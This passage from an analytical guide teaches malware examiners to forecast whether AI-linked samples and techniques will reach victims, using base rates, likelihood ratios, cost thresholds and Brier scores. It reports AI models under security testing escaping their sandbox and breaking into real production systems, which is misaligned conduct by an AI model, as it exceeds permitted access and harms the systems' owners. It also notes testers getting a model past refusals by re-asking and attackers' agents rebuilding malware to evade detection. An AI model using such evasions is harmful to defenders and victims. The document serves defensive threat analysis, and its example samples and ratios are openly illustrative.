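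If that lag holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warns against assuming this, because it measured the lag before developers of open models had tried to match the large jumps that began in April. In July it found that a newer open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models, though that alone doesn't show whether the gap was growing. If an attacker can use only open models, the examiner should add the lag to any wait calculated from the best closed models.

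Cost is rarely the obstacle. A long attempt on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models on The Last Ones, but an attacker can afford to run it many times. When it refused a task, AISI's testers could usually get it to comply by asking again.

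### When the malware depends on a provider

Most malware that calls an AI model has a weakness that other malware lacks. Each time it needs an answer, it sends its API key to the model's provider, which can recognise the key and cancel it. Every copy that uses the key then gets an error message instead of instructions. The provider doesn't have to find the infected computers.

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a second way to use this dependence. Its lead author also led the PromptLock project. An organisation would put invisible marks in some of its documents, and AI providers would refuse any upload that contained one. In a test against a program like PromptLock, this stopped the attack while it was still examining files, before it had encrypted any. The defence works only if the provider checks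 for the marks, so it would not stop a criminal running a private model.

Attackers have several ways around a cancelled key. PROMPTSPY's operators can send the malware a new one, and CLOSEDQUORUM uses four models, so several companies may have to act to cut it off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also mentions illegal resellers of access to commercial models. A cancelled key is therefore strong evidence that a sample will stay harmless if its operator has abandoned it, but weak evidence if the operator is still active.

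An attacker who runs an open-weight model no longer depends on a provider. If the model runs on the attacker's own server, the malware still has to contact that server, and defenders can block the address or seize the machine as they would any command-and-control server. If the model runs on the victim's computer, there may be no outside connection to block.

Running the model on the victim's computer is difficult because few victims have a machine that could run one as large as PromptLock's. Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, tested seven much smaller models that malware might carry inside itself. The best one could write working code for two simple tasks almost every time, given five tries and a suitably structured request. Hortea and colleagues still think such models need too much computing power for widespread use in malware,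 but they expect this limit to weaken as small models improve.

So the next generation could remove the obstacle of size. But a small model that can do only simple, well-specified jobs would add as little as PROMPTSTEAL's larger one did.

### The operator's skill

The Talos study is also the best recent evidence on how much skill an attacker still needs. Its prompt logs came from attackers' own machines, where they had been running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Some were writing malware, others were expanding criminal campaigns, and many were looking for software flaws.

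Biasini reports that beginners could produce malicious programs that technically worked but did little, and that they could not improve these programs much. Experts got far more from the same kinds of tools, including what Talos calls "astonishing capabilities". An examiner who finds a working but limited program should therefore consider whether its author is likely to be able to improve it.

The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from AI. Experts write better malware than beginners even without it, and Talos did not compare the same people with and without a model. The sample is also limited to attackers who exposed their logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Attackers who protect their logs may well be more skilled, so the study could underestimate what the best attackers do with AI.

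Better models should weaken this obstacle more than most other obstacles. A beginner needs to know something about computers to read an error message and decide what to try next, but in the Zero Energy test, the models needed only a broad goal and handled the errors themselves. Tacit knowledge is less of a barrier here than in biological attacks, because the model can do the work itself instead of explaining it to a person in a lab. The Talos logs predate the Astra models, so the gap they show between beginners and experts may already be wider than the gap with current tools.

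Skill still matters for catching the model's omissions. A competent extortionist would have noticed before JadePuffer's first attack that the program discarded the encryption key, though JadePuffer's operator soon fixed the mistake.

### Victims, money and defenders

AI agents have made some kinds of delivery easier. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC says attackers' AI frameworks search exhaustively and learn immediately from failure. They can find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. But the weaknesses they exploit are not new, and the NCSC thinks ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Delivery is becoming less of an obstacle for a prototype that breaks into neglected servers, but a better model does not make delivery easier for one like PromptLock,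 which someone first has to install by hand, until somebody adds a way in.

Making money depends even less on the model. A model can estimate what a victim could pay or write the ransom note, but it cannot create a buyer for data that nobody wants. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Early ransomware was held back by a lack of payment methods. Those methods now exist, so a new extortion tool would not be delayed for that reason. But a technique with no obvious way to make money may stay unused however good the models become.

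Defenders' response is the hardest obstacle to judge, because both sides get better models. The NCSC warns that future attack frameworks may be harder to detect than today's, while AI has helped software makers fix flaws at record rates. But defenders cannot yet hand work to AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, quotes an NCSC official who thinks automated defence will struggle to keep pace. An attacker can let an agent take reckless actions on someone else's network, but a defender who does this on their own network may shut down their company.

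The table applies the method to artifacts from earlier cases. It concerns each program as its maker left it, so someone else using the same technique might face a different obstacle.

| Artifact | Main obstacle | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| MalTerminal | Access: OpenAI retired the endpoint it calls | No, but a small edit would |
| PROMPTFLUX | Delivery: it cannot break into a device | Only if the author used the model to add a way in |
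| PromptLock | Delivery: its makers left out any means of infection | No |
| JadePuffer's first version | Money: victims who paid could not recover their data | Possibly, but its operator fixed it anyway |
| ARTEX | Defenders: its attacks are easy to notice | Possibly, if newer models work more quietly |

Model ability is not the main obstacle in any of the five cases. This is partly because they are all well known, and a prototype whose model could not do the job would have attracted less attention.

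### Whether the old base rates still hold

Some people conclude from lists like this that deployment was always the hard part, so the old base rates should still hold as models improve. Unit 42's low count of AI-linked files on customers' computers fits this view, as does the fact that attacks have not risen in step with newly discovered flaws. Martin reported in September 2026 that no comparable rise in attacks had followed the surge in patches. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, still found no corresponding rise in exploitation in early November, although the head of the NCSC expected incidents to increase sharply.

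The opposing view is that the old rates come from a time when models could not carry out an attack. As recently as March 2026 no model had finished The Last Ones, so nobody could have used one for an equivalent attack on a real company. Biasini points to a case from the summer in which models under test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into real production systems, and argues that "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent". Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, according to Martin's September article. Most of the break-ins used basic methods, such as trying exposed passwords. If a model can get in that way by accident, attackers do not always have to solve delivery separately themselves.

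Attackers have begun to supply the missing intent. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This doesn't necessarily contradict the reports of no wider surge in exploitation, because AI-assisted attacks may be replacing some manual ones, and attacks on old weaknesses don't add to the count of newly exploited flaws. The size of the increase is uncertain because Martin's account gives no figures and noisy tools are easy to recognise.

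For a single recovered file, the old base rates remain the better starting point. Most such files are demonstrations, tests or abandoned work, and a better model does not give their makers a reason to attack anyone. The rates are much less trustworthy for techniques that used to need days of skilled labour inside a network. Attackers left those techniques alone partly because the work was slow and expensive, and a model can now do some of it for less than $200. If a technique went unused because it was unprofitable or because an easier one existed, as with Blue Pill, cheaper labour gives an examiner little reason to expect attackers to adopt it now.

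## Making the forecast and deciding what to do

An old base rate gives an examiner a starting figure for a recovered file. The examiner then has to adjust that figure for the file's contents and decide whether the result justifies spending money or disturbing anyone. Before doing either, it helps to write down exactly what the forecast is about.

### Writing a question that somebody can score

"Will this malware become a threat?" is too vague, because two people could look back at the same events a year later and give different answers. A better question names the event, the people involved, the deadline and the evidence that would settle it. For a ransomware sample, an examiner might ask:

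*Between 5 December 2026 and 5 December 2027, will anyone run this file, or a later version built from its code, on an organisation's computers without its consent? The answer is yes if the victim, a government agency or a security company that investigated the attack reports it by 5 June 2028.*

The extra six months allow for slow investigations, but some attacks stay hidden for longer, so a "no" means only that nobody confirmed an attack.

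The question includes later versions because attackers can now replace a file quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. A question about one exact file could resolve as "no" while the group went on using almost the same program.

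Forecasts also need to define words such as "autonomous". The software company SoftwareSeni treats JadePuffer as proof that fully autonomous ransomware exists, while Aaron Walton of Expel points out that a person directed it, so both could claim to have won a bet on "fully autonomous ransomware". A forecast about whether a model chose the commands between the break-in and the encryption would leave less room for disagreement.

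The examiner should separately forecast whether anyone will use the technique against a real victim with any program, using the same dates and standard of proof. An attack with the sample would also count as a use of its technique, so the technique's probability can't be lower than the sample's.

### Updating the odds

Odds are a convenient way to combine a base rate with clues. They compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 3 percent becomes 0.03 / 0.97, or odds of about 0.031. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

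new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the clue is if attackers will use the sample than if they won't. Suppose 60 percent of the samples that attackers use have a live command server, compared with 3 percent of the others. The ratio is 60/3, or 20. Out of 1,000 samples with a 3 percent base rate, attackers use 30, and 18 of those have a live server. About 29 of the 970 unused samples also have one. The odds that attackers will use a sample with a live server are therefore 18 to 29, or about 0.62. The rule gives the same result (0.031 × 20).

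The two samples here and their ratios are invented for illustration. Sample A has a live command server (ratio 20) and lures written for real people (ratio 5). Sample B has a placeholder where the attacker's payment address should be (ratio 0.1, meaning the clue is ten times as common among unused samples as among used ones). Measuring real ratios would take a large collection of samples for which somebody knew whether each was used.

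For sample A, the new odds are 0.031 × 20 × 5, or 3.1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, and 3.1 / 4.1 is about 76 percent. For sample B, the new odds are 0.031 × 0.1, or 0.0031, which is a probability of about 0.3 percent.

The starting figure of 3 percent comes from Unit 42's count of 12 files out of 405. Flaws in that count bias the figure both upward and downward, so the calculation is worth repeating with a lower and a higher figure.

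| Starting probability | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 76% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 92% | 1.1% |

Sample B is unlikely to hurt anyone, whichever row is right. The forecast for sample A is much less settled, and an examiner who reported only "76 percent" would hide that uncertainty.

The starting figure also has to fit how the file was found. Unit 42 drew heavily on public collections and published research, so its rate makes little sense for a file found on a victim's computer. Somebody has already used that file, and the only open question is whether they will use it again. An examiner also shouldn't count a clue twice by starting from the rate for samples with live servers and then multiplying by 20 because this one has a live server.

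Some clues that look impressive should get a likelihood ratio close to 1. Anthropic reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because lone operators with AI now run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. So polished code is weak evidence that a well-funded group wrote it and intends to use it. A placeholder payment address should lower the odds of real use but not rule it out, since JadePuffer's ransom note contained an example address and still appeared in a real company's database.

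### Clues that come together

Multiplying the ratios for sample A assumed that the two clues were independent within each group, so that a live server would make lures no more or less likely. That assumption is doubtful because security testers account for many of the unused samples with live servers, and they also write lures aimed at their clients' staff.

Suppose that in the same 1,000 samples, lures appear in half of the used ones and a tenth of the unused ones, a ratio of 5. But suppose also that lures appear in a quarter of the 29 unused samples with live servers, because so many of those 29 are security tests. About seven unused samples then have both clues, compared with nine used ones. Once the examiner knows about the server, the lures have a ratio of only 2, and the forecast for sample A falls from 76 to 55 percent.

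If the lures added nothing, it would fall to 38 percent.

The error can be worse when the features are reassuring. Suppose sample B also contacted only local addresses and had debug logging switched on, like many of Unit 42's demonstration files. If the examiner gave each of the three features a ratio of 0.1, the forecast would drop to about 0.003 percent, or 1 in 32,000. Nobody knows enough about malware authors to justify a forecast that low. It is safer to treat the three features as a single clue that the sample is still a draft, and to give that clue one ratio.

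### The technique over the next twelve months

Sample B's technique may have much better prospects than sample B. Suppose researchers first demonstrated it 20 months ago and nobody has yet used it on a victim. In the earlier estimate from ten AI techniques, 90 percent were still unused 20 months after their demonstration and 50 percent after 32 months. For a technique that has already gone unused for 20 months, the chance of a first use in the next twelve is therefore

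1 − 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.44

or 44 percent. The same method gives only 10 percent for a technique that researchers demonstrated last month, because just one of the ten reached victims within about a year.

A second estimate can start from whatever is holding the technique back. Suppose the technique needs a better open-weight model than criminals have now. The examiner might put the chance of such a model appearing early enough in the year at 80 percent. If it appears, there might be a 75 percent chance that some group uses it for the technique before the deadline, and then an 85 percent chance that an investigator confirms the attack in time. Multiplying the three gives 51 percent.

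The two methods agree fairly well here, but they are not independent, because anyone guessing the second set of numbers has the same past cases in mind. The evidence doesn't allow a forecast more precise than "about half", which is still more than 150 times the forecast for sample B.

A confirmed victim should sharply raise the forecast for a technique, as the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows. By its September 2026 report, Anthropic had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free tools such as PentAGI now give anyone much of the necessary software. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they are good evidence that the method spread widely but not of how common it has become.

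### When to act

A probability doesn't tell anyone what to do until they compare it with what is at stake. The usual rule is to act when

probability of the attack × avoidable loss > cost of acting

The avoidable loss is the part of the damage that the action would prevent, which may be much smaller than the total damage. Unit 42 says that none of the AI-linked samples in its study needed a new detection method. This is a security company's assessment of its own products, but if it is even roughly right, a well-protected organisation gains less from special measures than headlines suggest.

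Suppose a successful attack with sample A would cost a company $2 million. The company's ordinary defences have a 50 percent chance of stopping the attack. A thorough search of its computers, with new monitoring, would raise that to 90 percent and cost $20,000. If an attack comes, the search reduces the expected loss by 40 percent of $2 million, or $800,000. The search is therefore worthwhile if the probability of an attack on the company is above 20,000 / 800,000, or 2.5 percent.

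The 76 percent forecast is the chance that attackers use sample A against anybody, so it isn't directly comparable to that threshold. If the company has a 1 in 200 chance of being among the victims, its own risk is about 0.38 percent. The search would then save about $3,000 on average, much less than it costs.

Blocking the address of sample A's server is a cheaper measure that passes the test. It might cost $500 in staff time and raise the chance of stopping the attack from 50 to 70 percent. This would save about $1,500 on average, so the company should block the address and skip the search.

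The answer changes if the lures name the company's employees. The company's chance of being a target might then be one in two, which would put its risk at 38 percent and the average saving from the search at about $300,000.

Using a base rate of 1 or 10 percent instead of 3 percent would not change any of these decisions. At all three rates, the search fails the test if the company is an ordinary bystander and passes if the lures name its staff. A week spent refining the base rate would therefore be wasted, whereas reading the lures could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

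An AI company can sometimes justify acting on a very unlikely threat, because it can protect every potential victim at once. If sample B relied on an API key and cancelling it would prevent $1 million of total damage, a 0.3 percent chance of an attack would justify spending up to about $3,000. Cancelling a key usually costs much less, unless an innocent customer's business depends on it. In that case the company might call the customer first, but not wait long. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

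The rule treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a large chance of a modest one. A company that would go bankrupt after one successful attack has good reason to act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

### What should change the forecast

It is best to decide in advance which observations would change a forecast and by how much, because an examiner who waits until the evidence arrives may be tempted to explain it away. The table lists these observations for the two invented samples and for sample B's technique, again with illustrative ratios.

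| Observation | Forecast affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client confirms that sample A belongs to an authorised test (ratio 0.01) | Sample A | 76% | 3% |
| Sample A's server goes offline and no new version appears for three months (ratio 0.2) | Sample A | 76% | 38% |
| A new version of sample B has a live server and a working payment address | Sample B | 0.3% | 38% |
| A capable enough open-weight model comes out early in the year | Sample B's technique | 51% | 64% |

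In the third row, the examiner drops the old ratio of 0.1 because the placeholder is gone, then starts again from 3 percent and uses the ratio of 20 for the live server.

A confirmed attack by another program using the same technique would settle the question about the technique. It would barely change the forecast for sample B, because sample B would still be an unfinished file with nowhere to send the money.

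### The paper that called most ransomware AI-driven

A forecast can also go wrong because a published statistic is wrong. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that AI was driving 80 percent of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked at a cybersecurity centre at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two at the company Safe Security.

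The paper's exact figure was 2,272 out of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83 percent. The 2,272 were all the attacks in 2024 by eight ransomware groups that the paper had labelled as users of AI, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. If one member of a gang had once asked a chatbot to correct an email, this method would have counted hundreds of the gang's attacks as AI attacks.

The evidence for the labels was also poor. For four of the eight groups, the list cites general overviews by the US cybersecurity agency. For Akira, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the following year. The label is better supported for FunkSec, because several research teams think a model wrote some of its code. If only FunkSec's 74 attacks counted, the share would be 2.6 percent. Other groups may have used AI without anyone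 noticing, so this isn't a good estimate of the true share either, but it shows how much the result depended on the labels.

Siegel and colleagues also presented the 2017 worm WannaCry as an example of AI-powered malware. They used BlackMamba and DeepLocker to illustrate how AI makes attacks harder to stop, although researchers built both as demonstrations.

The figure spread for months before many people publicly disputed it. Sivesind told readers of a security news site that the statistic "isn't theoretical" (*When Ransomware Meets AI*, September 2025). According to Expel, executives who had read only the headline used the paper to justify spending on security.

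Security researchers then criticized the paper and its method. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it accused almost every major ransomware group of using AI without evidence. He said he monitored many of these groups and that the claim was untrue. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, said he laughed at the title and even harder at the methodology.

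Hutchins later told Expel that none of the paper's claims were factual, which is an overstatement given the evidence about FunkSec. He also dated the first generative AI model to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but GPT-2 was generating text in 2019. His objection still holds because WannaCry predates both models.

MIT Sloan removed the paper from its website later in 2025 and posted a notice saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes the withdrawal as temporary. Techzine reports that the school also gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title. Siegel promised a revised version and told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware was growing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. Both points are reasonable, but the original paper's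 title included its 80 percent figure.

Critics also saw a possible conflict of interest, because Safe Security funded the collaboration and two MIT professors sat on the company's board. That connection is a reason to check the work carefully, but the counting method was wrong whether or not anyone stood to gain.

Even if the 80 percent figure had been correct, the examiner could not have used it as a starting probability for sample A or B, because it would have been the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI. The examiner needs the share of AI-linked samples that attackers use.

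### What publishing gives away

An accurate report can also do harm if it helps attackers copy what it describes. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues tested this at the security company Trend Micro. They gave an AI coding tool the company's published analysis of malware from Earth Alux, an espionage group, and had it write something similar. The result resembled the original about as closely as the published description allowed, but someone with technical skill still had to finish it before it would work.

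ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* presents this as something hackers already do, though the company ran the experiment itself. Attackers certainly read such reports. Flores and colleagues mention leaked conversations in which members of the Conti ransomware gang discussed them. But this doesn't show that criminals have given a report to a model and got working malware back.

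Flores and colleagues conclude that the benefits of publishing "significantly outweigh the risks". They list benefits, such as helping other companies detect the same attack, but don't measure the benefits or the risks. Security companies also have a commercial reason to keep publishing. The balance may have shifted since the test, which used a Claude model from 2025, because a newer model would probably leave less for a skilled person to finish.

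Robert McArdle of Trend Micro told ITPro that reports should still warn people about an attack and explain how to defend against it, but don't always need to show the low-level code. This is sensible advice for protecting the details of a sample, but it does little to conceal the technique, which the report's title alone may reveal.

Even a vague warning about a software flaw can be enough for someone to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before a public fix existed. This is one person's experience, and the software was open source, so the agents could search its code. Someone who hears a rumour about malware usually has no code to search, so leaving out details should protect more there.

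When a software maker distributes a fix, it also gives AI systems such as exploit_agent something to study. Keeping the fix secret would leave every user exposed, so the better response is to install it faster.

Publication also weakens later evidence about who made a piece of malware. Suppose an unusual feature appears in 50 percent of one group's files and 1 percent of everyone else's. Finding it makes the odds that the group is responsible 50 times higher. If a published report leads copycats to add the feature until 10 percent of other files have it, finding it makes those odds only 5 times higher. Flores and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the victims, the servers and the attacker's aims as well as the code.

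A reasonable compromise is to publish the malware's behaviour, file fingerprints and server addresses, and to share complete prompts and code privately with other defenders. The description of behaviour will probably stay useful longest, because a group like the one whose agents rebuild detected malware can change a fingerprint in minutes, but any program it builds to steal passwords still has to read them.

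### Stating confidence and keeping score

A forecast should come with a separate statement of how confident the analyst is in it, because confidence and likelihood are different. Someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, assigns probability ranges to words such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent). Under the directive, analysts should also not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

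For sample A, the examiner could write that an attack within twelve months is likely, at 76 percent. The examiner would then explain in a second sentence that confidence is low, because nobody has measured the ratios and other reasonable starting figures give probabilities from 50 to 92 percent. For sample B, the examiner could be much more confident that the probability is below 2 percent.

When the deadline passes, the Brier score shows how good the forecasts were. It is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability and square the result. The score is the average over all N forecasts:

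Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the attack happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecast of 76 percent scores 0.06 if the attack happens and 0.58 if it doesn't. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so forecasters who exaggerate in either direction should expect worse scores.

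Attackers rarely use any particular sample, so a low score can be misleading. Suppose three examiners each judge the same 100 samples, and attackers later use three of those samples.

| Examiner | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the base rate | 3% for every sample | 0.029 |
| Reads the clues well | 76% for four samples, including the three that attackers use, and 0.3% for the rest | 0.008 |
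| Sees threats everywhere | 76% for twenty samples, including the three that attackers use, and 0.3% for the rest | 0.100 |

The alarmed examiner's score of 0.100 is more than three times as bad as the score from forecasting the base rate every time without opening any files, though it is better than the 0.25 from always guessing 50 percent. An examiner's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the base-rate score.

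Forecasts about samples need to be scored separately from forecasts about techniques. Otherwise, an examiner could get an excellent average by correctly dismissing hundreds of samples, which would hide a poor record on the few techniques that spread.
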